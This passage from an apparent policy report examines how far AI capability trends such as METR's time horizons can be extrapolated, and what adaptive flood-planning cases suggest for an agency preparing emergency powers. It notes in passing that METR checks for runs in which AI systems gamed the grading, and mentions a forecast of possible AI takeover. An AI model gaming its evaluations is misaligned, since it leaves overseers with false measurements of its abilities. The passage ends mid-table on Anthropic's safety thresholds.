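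Derbyshire and colleagues defend experiments against critics who think a laboratory removes everything that makes strategy difficult. They argue that researchers can test the same idea in different settings, instead of repeating an identical experiment, and see whether the effect recurs. By that standard, one randomised experiment on a fishery and one uncontrolled workshop with transport experts give some support to the claim that scenarios shift people towards flexible or robust choices. The claim that scenarios reduce overconfidence has held up much less well.

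The European review also casts doubt on whether scenarios prepare people for surprises, which is the main reason for using them. A 1999 commission on American national security, which warned of terrorist attacks on the scale that came two years later, examined 20 earlier scenario studies in its field and found that all of them tended to extend current concerns. In another analysis, only about half of 22 scenario studies included any sharp break, and none of those built on formal models did. Building scenarios from two axes can make this worse, because planners remove combinations that look inconsistent, and surprising combinations often look inconsistent. The Centre for Future Generations may have excluded a surprising scenario this way when it left out an early race between the United States and China.

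Most other field evidence consists of stories. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls the published accounts of success "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint", because they don't cover when the method fails or how it works. Failures are more informative. Managers may reject scenarios that show a threat they can't respond to, so a workshop on uncontrollable AI may achieve little unless the organisers also propose actions ministers can take. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a failed exercise with a successful one and suggests interviewing participants beforehand, which can reveal whether an organisation is ready. In organisations that aren't, people defend a failing strategy, postpone hard choices or pass them to others.

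Even a successful workshop may change nothing. Shell's 1972 scenarios impressed top management, but most of the company's decision centres did not act on them. Phadnis (2025) writes in *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* that many organisations still fail to use what they learn from scenarios in their decisions, and recommends connecting the exercise to the organisation's other processes. The agency could, for example, hold the workshop just before the budget round and require each funding bid to explain how the proposal would fare in every scenario.

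## How far can AI trends be extrapolated?

The demand experiment suggests that an agency should leave its forecasting to a statistical method, but the method needs a reliable trend to extend. For AI, the trend used is usually METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time. In March 2025 METR estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, and by November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months. An agency that had extended the seven-month trend would have missed this speedup. Before extending the newer trend, an agency needs to know how much of the speedup is real and whether the new rate is likely to last.

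### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can grade. It pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff then run each AI system six times on every task and check for runs in which it gamed the grading. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, fit a logistic curve to each system's results:

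log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the system's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The system succeeds half the time when the right-hand side is zero, so the 50 per cent horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, this horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The system's 80 per cent horizon is only about 26 minutes, which is the more relevant figure for planners who need reliable work.

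METR's time horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people, not by how long an AI system works on them, and systems usually finish several times faster than people. The people METR times come to each task without background, much like new hires. A two-hour horizon also does not mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

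METR's seven-month doubling time covers 2019 to 2025. METR noted then that the pace since 2024 might be faster, perhaps a doubling every three to five months, but it had only six data points for this (*METR Time Horizons*, 2026). When METR released a larger set of tasks in January 2026, the same analysis gave growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's estimates again, using much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), they found that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

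### Weak points in the measurement

The longest time horizons are the least certain. METR can only estimate a system's horizon if the system fails some tasks and passes others, and by early 2026 the best systems passed nearly all of them. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a 13-fold range equal to more than a year of progress even at the faster rate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the enlarged set of tasks nearly saturated, and from May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Joel Becker of METR said that staff were "increasingly nervous" about the figures they published, according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*. For much of 2026, METR's data showed that AI was improving but not precisely how fast.

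A second problem is the formula's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. A flexible curve predicted results left out of the fit better than the formula's straight line did. The curve is nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

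GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so some of the growth that followed took less improvement than the plot suggests. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, and their correction matters little for systems already well past 30 minutes. It matters more for extrapolation, because measuring next year's systems will require tasks longer than any in Nguyen and Fithian's data, and nobody knows how steeply difficulty rises with length for such tasks. If difficulty barely rises between a week and a month, the horizon could jump without much gain in ability. If it rises steeply, steady improvement would look like a plateau. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that every measure of AI has this problem, because one more unit never reliably means the same amount of improvement.

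Changing the test also changes the measured trend. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record on 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and found seven that METR had measured on both the 2025 and the January 2026 versions of its test. A gap of one doubling between two systems on the old version became about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.02 to 1.39. At the central estimate, a seven-month doubling time would fall to 5.8 months with no change in the AI systems. Even at the top of the interval it would fall only to about five months, so the new test alone probably does not explain a drop to 3.6. But seven systems are too few to settle the matter, and Costa estimates that researchers would need about 31 measured on both versions to detect a 10 per cent distortion.

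Only seven of the 62 systems have both a METR horizon and a public estimate of the computation used to train them. Companies rarely disclose that figure for closed systems, and METR's measurements in the sample cover no open-weight ones. Planners therefore have almost no data on whether a limit on computing power would slow the horizon's growth. METR also produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, so if its tasks happen to suit the way companies train their systems, most of the evidence is biased in the same way.

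### From test tasks to real work

AI systems do best where a program can check the answer, because companies can then train them on millions of attempts. METR's November update therefore included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when AI systems designed new evaluations, METR staff judged none of them useful, and that the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had similar results when it gave six leading systems some of its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

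*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated 80 per cent horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on tasks inside their own companies. The extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Each factor is only about five doublings, or a year and a half at the recent rate. If the ratio stayed constant, a planner could still estimate real-world ability from the plot by adding an 18-month delay.

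Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation did. This may be partly because staff give the agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some progress. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. That is fast progress, but these tasks are still much shorter than a working week.

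### How earlier forecasts turned out

Researchers cannot yet score forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, but they can score forecasts of shorter-term progress and see whether forecasters have moved their predicted arrival dates earlier or later.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have moved sharply earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that, between two surveys of AI researchers held a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. On the forecasting site Metaculus, estimates for its definitions of general AI went from about 50 years away to about five. Forecasters who use all the available evidence should move their dates later about as often as earlier, since anyone who expects to choose an earlier date next year could choose it now. Revisions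 this large, and in the same direction across several methods, suggest that the earlier forecasts gave too little weight to the trends.

Forecasting tournaments provide similar evidence. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-range questions, put the chance at 2.3 per cent, and AI experts put it at 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks several hundred experts for dated forecasts at regular intervals. Its questions about 2030 and beyond cannot be scored for years.

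Trend extrapolation did better, though it was also too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote in early 2026 that a month earlier the best measured horizon had been about five hours, and that the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The researcher already felt that their own month-old forecasts were much too conservative. By November the horizon was about 40 hours, so the old trend was too low by a factor of about two, or a few months of progress. A planner who had also extended the faster 2024–2025 trend, which implied about 40 to 50 hours, would have had a range that included the result. The test changed in the meantime, so the match is only approximate.

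*METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind many of the recent gains. The November figures showed no sign of a slowdown.

The AI Futures Project is the clearest exception to the general caution. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace in the group's scenario. They later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. Meanwhile, the group moved its forecast dates later and then earlier again.

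| Published | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, *AI 2027* | Full automation of coding | Early 2027, in the story |
| End of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 (all the forecasters) |

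The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher is the harder milestone, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The November revision was larger than it appears from the dates, because the group now expects the harder milestone before its April date for the easier one.

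Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the most important reason for the change was METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at one company. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 per cent. The group, which many people considered alarmist, had overestimated progress on benchmarks in 2025 and, by its own account, underestimated AI's contribution to research in 2026. Most other forecasters had underestimated progress.

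These errors do not justify moving every forecast earlier by a fixed amount, because many forecasters have already adjusted for them.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The error formula for a trend does not account for changes in the trend's rate, which AI could cause by doing part of the research. The doubling time could then keep shrinking until something else, such as the supply of computing power, limited the research.

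Early evidence that AI speeds up software developers was poor. A February update by METR (2026) described a trial from early 2025 in which AI tools made tasks take 19 per cent longer, with an interval of 2 to 39 per cent. METR thought developers had since become faster with AI, but its newer data were weak because the pay and the mix of participants had changed. In a later METR (2026) survey, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. People are not very good at judging such gains in their own work, and METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these estimates.

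In July, METR (2026) estimated how much total research output would increase if researchers at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, were producing eight times as much code. Coding is only part of research. If it took half of a researcher's time before AI, total output would be 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times its previous level under a standard economic model, and more than twice that level under every model METR tried. These estimates assume the new code is as good as the old.

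Making researchers more productive speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because progress also depends on computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated in spring 2026 that staff working four times as fast would make AI progress about 1.75 times faster. Its author thought a fourfold increase in staff speed was very unlikely at the time and guessed 1.55 instead, but said that a fourfold increase would cut the expected wait for an automated coder from four years to about 1.3.

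METR then examined whether progress itself had sped up. Over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, its staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data on test results, computing power, hiring and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its systems on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3.

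The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *前OpenAI研究员改口*, reproduces METR's chart, in which the score rises by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

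METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up. A ratio of 1.9 is an increase of 0.9 over the old rate of progress, and 80 per cent of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. This figure surprised Lifland and colleagues, and it is close to what Redwood Research had expected from a fourfold increase in the speed of staff. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

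Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR published its overall conclusions freely, and says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80 per cent, the number that matters most for extrapolation. A speed-up produced mostly by ordinary causes such as better training data could fade as those gains ran out, whereas one produced mostly by AI should grow as AI improves.

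The comparison with other companies is also ambiguous. When METR included systems from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its systems' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its systems to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make its scores more accurate.

The public version of the index is also rising faster. Its best score had been growing by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous one and ahead of the earlier trend. This supports METR's finding that something changed, but not its estimate of the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a faster pace on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, and warned that progress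 on tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

Economic data can also mislead when it combines companies growing at different rates. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it, even with no change in either company's rate. Any index that follows whichever company is in front could have the same flaw, which METR avoids by comparing Anthropic with its own past.

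### One year ahead and five years ahead

The table shows the effect of extrapolating further ahead. It extends the November horizon of about one working week at the old rate, at the recent rate, and at a rate that starts at the recent one and doubles every year, as it might if AI did more and more of the research.

| Assumption | One year ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 3 working weeks | 8 working years |
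| Doubles every 3.6 months | 10 working weeks | 2,000 working years |
| Starts at 3.6 months, pace doubles yearly | 28 working weeks | No meaningful figure |

The top of the one-year forecast range is about nine times the bottom, which is wide but usable. On well-specified software work, the best systems of late 2027 will probably complete tasks that take a person between a few weeks and half a year. An agency that wants testers ready by then should start collecting tasks of that length now, because somebody has to attempt each one to establish how long it takes. The agency should not assume the same ability in work that depends on judgement, where the trend is weaker and few people have measured it.

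The five-year figures are not really forecasts, because no one can time a person on a task that takes 2,000 years. Even the eight-year figure at the old rate is longer than any task METR could test. Horizons are also hard to link to consequences. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear what time horizon would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers, which has a clearer end point but relies heavily on engineers' own reports.

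Forecasts based on the same recent evidence differ by years. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated several measures and got dates for a superhuman AI researcher from early 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the measure and on how much further acceleration they assumed. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, while the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. The researchers' median of 2047 comes from a survey that predates the recent speed-up, so it deserves less weight than it did. But the objections about judgement and real-world work still apply to the earliest dates.

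Acceleration also shortens the time between a warning and the harm, so a five-year average is less useful for AI than for solar panels. If emergency powers take five years to go from first draft to working office, the agency cannot predict from the trend when it will need them, but the trend is a good reason not to count on having all five years.

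## What adaptive plans have achieved in water and climate policy

The agency cannot predict from the trend in AI capabilities when it will need its emergency powers, so it may prefer to keep them ready and wait for a signal. This approach fails if nobody acts on the signal. Water planners have worked this way since at least 2012, long enough to see whether they kept monitoring and changed course when they had reason to.

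### London moves its dates

The Thames plan, which ties flood works to water levels, is probably the best-documented case. The Environment Agency reviewed its monitoring data in 2016 and 2021 and published the first full update in April 2023. It kept the final deadlines for two of the largest jobs and changed most of what comes before them.

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
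| Raise walls upstream of the Barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 | 15 years earlier |
| Choose the Barrier's long-term future | By 2050 | By 2040 | 10 years earlier |
| Plan the higher walls downstream | Takes 5 years | Takes 10 to 15 years | Start 5 to 10 years earlier |
| Finish the walls downstream | By 2040 | By 2040 | None |
| Have the chosen barrier system working | By 2070 | By 2070 | None |

Only the first change was a response to sea level rise, which will mean more Barrier closures. Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the sea has risen about as fast as the planners assumed in 2012, and finds no reason to move the 2070 date.

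The next two changes came from longer estimates of how much time the work takes. The agency now allows 30 years between choosing a barrier and operating it, up from 20. Planners who had only monitored the sea would not have discovered that mistake until they tried to start building. The AI agency should therefore re-estimate how long its emergency powers would take to use about as often as it checks what AI systems can do.

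If planning for the downstream walls takes 15 years, as now estimated, and the walls must be finished by 2040, planning had to start by 2025, even before allowing any time for construction. Under the old five-year estimate, it could have started as late as 2035. In 2023 the agency was still promising to develop a plan for raising these walls.

The reviews also caught errors unrelated to timing. The agency cut its estimate of the tidal habitat the estuary will lose by 2105 from 1,200 hectares to 598. In 2012 it had favoured two options for the Barrier, but it kept all the options open after a new economic assessment found their costs and benefits much closer together. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews* reports that most defences are in good condition but are wearing out faster because of climate change.

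So the monitoring works, and the planners have used it. No one knows yet whether they will build on time, because none of the major works in the table is due before 2040. So far the agency has only had to change dates in a document, which is much easier than committing billions of pounds.

### The Netherlands and the Antarctic ice

The Dutch Delta Programme, which covers flood safety and fresh water for the whole country, has a standing panel of experts to look out for surprises. Its members come from bodies such as the national weather institute, the environmental assessment agency and the public health institute, and a ministry official attends as an observer, according to the Delta Programme's *Signal Group* page. The panel normally writes to the Delta Commissioner, who leads the programme, every autumn.

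Its remit covers more than sea level. The 2021 report covered new climate research, that year's floods in the southern province of Limburg, long-term changes in land use and lessons from the pandemic. It also discussed whether the country should consider transformative strategies, meaning changes much larger than raising dikes. The Commissioner accepted the report and promised a reply the following spring, according to the Delta Programme (2021).

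In its November 2022 letter, the group said it did not want to "paint an apocalyptic picture" of a country swallowed by the sea. According to the Delta Programme (2023), the group took no position on whether to build homes in flood-prone areas but stressed that somebody had to take one. The experts can raise a question with the government every year, but the government can still leave it unanswered.

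The most serious signal came from new studies suggesting that the Antarctic ice sheet might melt faster than scientists had thought. The Delta Commissioner asked Deltares, a Dutch water research institute, what this would mean for the programme, and the results came out in September 2018. De Ingenieur's *Accelerated sea level rise poses a major challenge to the Dutch delta* reports that keeping the coastline in place could take twenty times as much sand as the country now adds to its beaches, and that the Netherlands needed a "Plan B" within ten years.

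The first response to the signal was therefore to do more research and set a deadline for having an alternative, without immediately changing the works. That seems about right given the evidence. The warning came from studies of Antarctic ice, and Dutch tide gauges had not shown a matching jump. Starting on a different coastline right away could have locked the country into an expensive mistake, but ignoring the studies would have lost years needed for a large project. People planning for AI will often have similar evidence, such as a credible argument that a trend will speed up, made before the main measurements show any change.

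The programme also has long-term funding, a legal basis and a planned evaluation every six years, as Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024) note in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*. Most places that have copied the method lack at least one of these.

### How long it takes to see the sea speed up

Dutch and British planners rely on projections and expert panels partly because tide gauges are slow to show a change in the rate of sea level rise. Winds and storms also affect each year's average sea level, so a few high years may not mean the rise has sped up.

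Suppose yearly averages scatter around the trend with a standard deviation s. The standard error of a rate estimated from n yearly readings is then roughly

standard error = s√(12/n³)

The table takes s as 25 mm, an illustrative figure, and applies the formula to a measured rise of 4.5 mm a year.

| Years of readings | Standard error, mm a year | 95 per cent range, mm a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | −0.9 to 9.9 |
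| 15 | 1.5 | 1.6 to 7.4 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 3.5 to 5.5 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 4.0 to 5.0 |

After ten years, a planner could not be sure that the sea was rising at all. The Thames reviews had this problem. In 2016 the Environment Agency reported a rise of about 4.5 mm a year between 1999 and 2014. That was slightly above the plan's projection, while the average over the previous 70 years was below it, so the same report could support either concern or reassurance. The 2021 review, which used readings back to 1990, put the recent rate at 3.6 mm a year. One of the researchers who assembled the Thames records nevertheless called the rise "rapidly accelerating" in the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over the last decade* (2021). These statements are compatible because the rate has clearly increased since the early twentieth century, but the rate over any 15 years is hard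 to estimate precisely.

Detecting a further speed-up takes longer still. Suppose that from 2018 the sea at Southend followed the highest official British projection, a rise of 1.15 m between 1990 and 2100. The rate of rise, starting from 3.6 mm a year, would have to increase by about 0.22 mm a year each year. After n years, the trend since 2018 would exceed the earlier trend by 0.11n mm a year. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this gap, it has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, which includes the uncertainty in the earlier trend. That would take about 24 years of readings, until 2042, two years after the Environment Agency is due to decide the Barrier's future. If the acceleration were half as strong, it would take about 36 years.

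This calculation is somewhat optimistic because it treats each year's fluctuation as independent. Real fluctuations tend to cluster, so planners would need even more data. They can recover some of the time by correcting readings for wind and tides and pooling several gauges. They can also monitor the causes, for example by measuring ice with satellites. Signals nearer the cause arrive earlier, but planners who use them depend more on a model of how the cause leads to the harm.

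An AI measure that doubles every few months shows a trend clearly distinguishable from noise much sooner than sea level does. But AI forecasters have far shorter records, and the tools they measure with keep changing.

### New Zealand's plan without an owner

New Zealand's environment ministry has recommended adaptive pathways for coastal planning since 2017. The best-documented attempt covers the Hawke's Bay coast between Clifton and Tangoio, where nearly 8,000 homes in and around Napier stand less than 1.5 m above the spring high tide mark.

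Three councils and local Māori trusts began planning for coastal hazards in late 2014. They picked the nine most urgent stretches of coast and drew up six possible pathways for each, according to Hawke's Bay Regional Council's *Clifton to Tangoio Coastal Hazards Strategy*. Two community panels worked through the choices over eleven workshops. For Haumoana, a low-lying settlement, their pathway is to spend about 50 years adding material to the beach and using groynes (low barriers) to help hold it there, and then to move people away from the shore.

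The councils accepted the panels' recommendations in 2018, but progress then slowed. The Ministry for the Environment's *Challenges with implementing the Clifton to Tangoio Coastal Hazards Strategy 2120* (2020) attributes this to three problems. The law did not make clear whether the regional council or the city and district councils had the main responsibility. The planning system was not designed for rules that change as new information arrives. And nobody had agreed how to split the cost, which consultants had estimated at NZ$130 million to 285 million over a century. Each council also worried that anything it agreed to would set a national precedent.

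Meanwhile, the planners worked on the signals. Traverse Environmental's *Adaptation Thresholds Development Report* (2022) describes how residents and council staff defined the conditions they would not tolerate. One threshold is reached when floods cut off an essential service to most of a community for at least 48 hours more often than once every five years. Another is reached when half the properties can no longer get insurance against coastal hazards. The triggers, which have to come before the thresholds, were still being developed.

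The gap between a trigger and its threshold has to be long enough to carry out the response. Adding to a beach takes months to arrange and a sea wall takes years, but moving a community is likely to take more than ten. If the councils want people out before their homes become uninsurable, they need a trigger that comes a decade before insurers withdraw, and insurers do not usually announce their plans that far ahead. Another threshold is any serious injury or death from coastal flooding or erosion, which is reached only after someone has been harmed.

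Thresholds based on rare events are also noisy. The five-year rule can be read as two such floods within five years. If floods of that size come once in ten years on average, a five-year period will still contain at least two of them about 9 per cent of the time. Over four successive periods, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 31 per cent. If the rate has quadrupled to one flood every two and a half years, a five-year period will still contain fewer than two of them about 41 per cent of the time.

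Some thresholds may move without anyone deciding to move them. Several in the Hawke's Bay list depend on whether half the residents think something, such as that they have permanently lost the use of the coast. A literature review attached to the Traverse Environmental report describes American research on social media posts, which found that as local floods became more common, people stopped remarking on them within two to eight years. A community that gets used to flooding might never reach a threshold based on its own opinion.

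The councils' joint committee finished its work in August 2024. For most areas, it proposed charging 70 per cent of the cost to properties in the affected areas, 25 per cent to the wider districts and 5 per cent to everyone in the region (Hawke's Bay Regional Council, *Coastal Hazards Joint Committee hands over Strategy development to Regional Council*, 2024). In 2025 Hawke's Bay Today reported that Hawke's Bay Regional Council had delayed the plan and that the plan's future was in doubt, because the works could cost up to NZ$34 million. In March 2026 the council was surveying residents about who should pay, with decisions due in its 2027 budget plan (*Community asked how coastal hazard risks should be funded*, 2026).

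Surface flooding hit the Haumoana coast in mid-2024. The panels had recommended beach works there from the outset, but more than a year after the flooding the councils still had not agreed how to fund them. The planners seem to have agreed on the pathway before anyone had the duty and the money to take the first step. Strictly, the councils did not ignore a trigger, because nobody had finished setting one. The AI agency would make the same mistake if it published a list of warning signs before settling which minister must respond to them.

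The Thames comes closer to a case where an indicator reached its limit and no action followed, because the Barrier closed 50 times in the year from mid-2013. The planners were right not to start raising walls, since closures soon fell back. An organisation may therefore have good reason not to respond to a reading, but outsiders will find it hard to tell good judgement from delay unless the plan specifies in advance how many readings should trigger action.

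### How many plans led to action

Haasnoot and her co-authors searched for every paper that cited one of three founding works on adaptive pathways and read 238 of them closely. Of these, 167 contained a case study, and 68 of those involved the people affected. Only 18 papers named the indicators that planners should monitor, and only 13 gave the values that should trigger the next step. They conclude that few pathways have been fully implemented, but give no number. They also cite a study that found plans resembling pathways in eight of 61 coastal regions.

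Haasnoot and Kwakkel helped to invent the method and a third author, Lawrence, helped to write New Zealand's guidance, so they had little reason to play down its success. They blame planning systems built around fixed plans, officials reluctant to leave developers uncertain, and pressure for quick profits during short political terms. American courts have rejected some adaptive water plans because the agencies could not say specifically enough how they would meet their legal duties. *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation* (2025), a review of ten years of practice in New Zealand, likewise finds that early action remains "elusive", though it credits the method with better monitoring and new ways of preparing officials for uncertainty.

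Understanding uncertainty does not always make officials more flexible. In one project that Haasnoot and colleagues describe, participants learned how uncertain the sea level was and used this to justify a fixed solution. They thought the law might not allow an adaptive one, and they were reluctant to prescribe future steps that might be hard to enforce. Along the Hutt River, near Wellington, residents turned down a staged plan. They asked for the most drastic step, moving homes to make room for the river, to be taken immediately because the money was available and might not be later. This was arguably the wiser choice, since a pathway that postpones its largest step assumes that a future government will still be willing to pay for it.

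Adaptive plans have had some benefits apart from getting things built. In South Australia, officials and residents on the Eyre Peninsula were relieved to learn that they did not need to do everything at once. Dutch participants found that they had more options than they had realised, and that they risked closing some off by accident. These benefits are real, but people report similar ones from scenario workshops.

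Adaptive planning in water and climate policy has so far produced many well-documented plans, some revised schedules and very few completed switches from one action to the next. Switches are rare partly because the plans are young, since a plan written in 2012 for a trigger expected in 2050 has not failed just because it has not yet led to action. Nobody has run a controlled comparison of flood damage or spending in places with and without adaptive plans. The record is better evidence about monitoring, which well-funded organisations with a legal duty have kept up, than about whether anyone takes the expensive steps on time.

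### Comparing methods on the same problem

Researchers cannot test two plans for London side by side, so they compare planning methods on computer models. In 2016 Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker applied two methods to an invented river based on part of the Rhine delta. One was pathways, and the other was robust decision making, which searches for the conditions under which a plan fails. They found the two complementary, because robust decision making was better at showing where a plan was vulnerable and pathways offered a natural way to respond to those vulnerabilities over time.

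Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, examined how much planners gain by considering many futures while they design a plan instead of only when they test it. They used a standard problem in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a shallow lake. Pollution brings economic benefits, and the lake slowly cleans itself, but if pollution passes a certain level, the lake becomes permanently polluted. The town does not know exactly how the lake behaves.

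They compared three ways of designing a policy. The simplest searches for good policies in one reference future, then tests them in many others. The next repeats the search in several futures, chosen because the first policies did badly in them. The most thorough searches for policies that do well across a whole set of futures. They applied each method to three kinds of policy: a schedule that fixes every year's releases in advance, a rule that sets releases ten years at a time, and a rule that the town applies afresh each year.

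Searching across more futures produced policies that were more robust in later tests but did worse in any single reference future, a loss specialists call the price of robustness. Policies that adapted to the state of the lake were more robust than fixed schedules, but adapting did not reduce this loss. Bartholomew and Kwakkel favour the middle method because it gains much of the robustness without the heaviest computing.

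For the AI agency, this suggests drafting the emergency bill for several futures from the start, instead of writing it for the most likely date and checking it against the others at the end. It also suggests that flexibility will not remove trade-offs, and that ministers who want the bill to work in a sudden takeoff should expect it to fit a slow one less well. However, the lake model leaves out disputes over who should pay, the problem that stopped Hawke's Bay. The simulated town measures its lake accurately and always follows its rule, so the results show what adaptive plans could achieve for an organisation without such disputes.

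## Have triggers worked in AI policy?

Unlike the simulated town, AI companies can ignore the rules they write for themselves. They have published such rules since 2023, and Karnofsky popularised the name "if-then commitments" for them in 2024. Under these commitments, if an AI system reaches a certain dangerous ability, the company must hold it back until certain safeguards are in place. In 2026 companies had to decide whether to act on their commitments. Whether they keep them matters to the agency, because it will need its emergency powers most if they don't.

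Companies publish the rules in documents called safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research group GovAI. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a system only if the system's abilities were well short of a threshold or the matching safeguards were already in place. This closely resembles an adaptive pathway. The threshold is the tipping point at which the existing safeguards stop being adequate, the tests are signposts, and the stronger safeguards are the next action on the map.

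### What Anthropic monitors and who decides

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds.

| Danger | Anthropic considers the threshold reached when | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Keep its present filters, access controls and security, or better ones |
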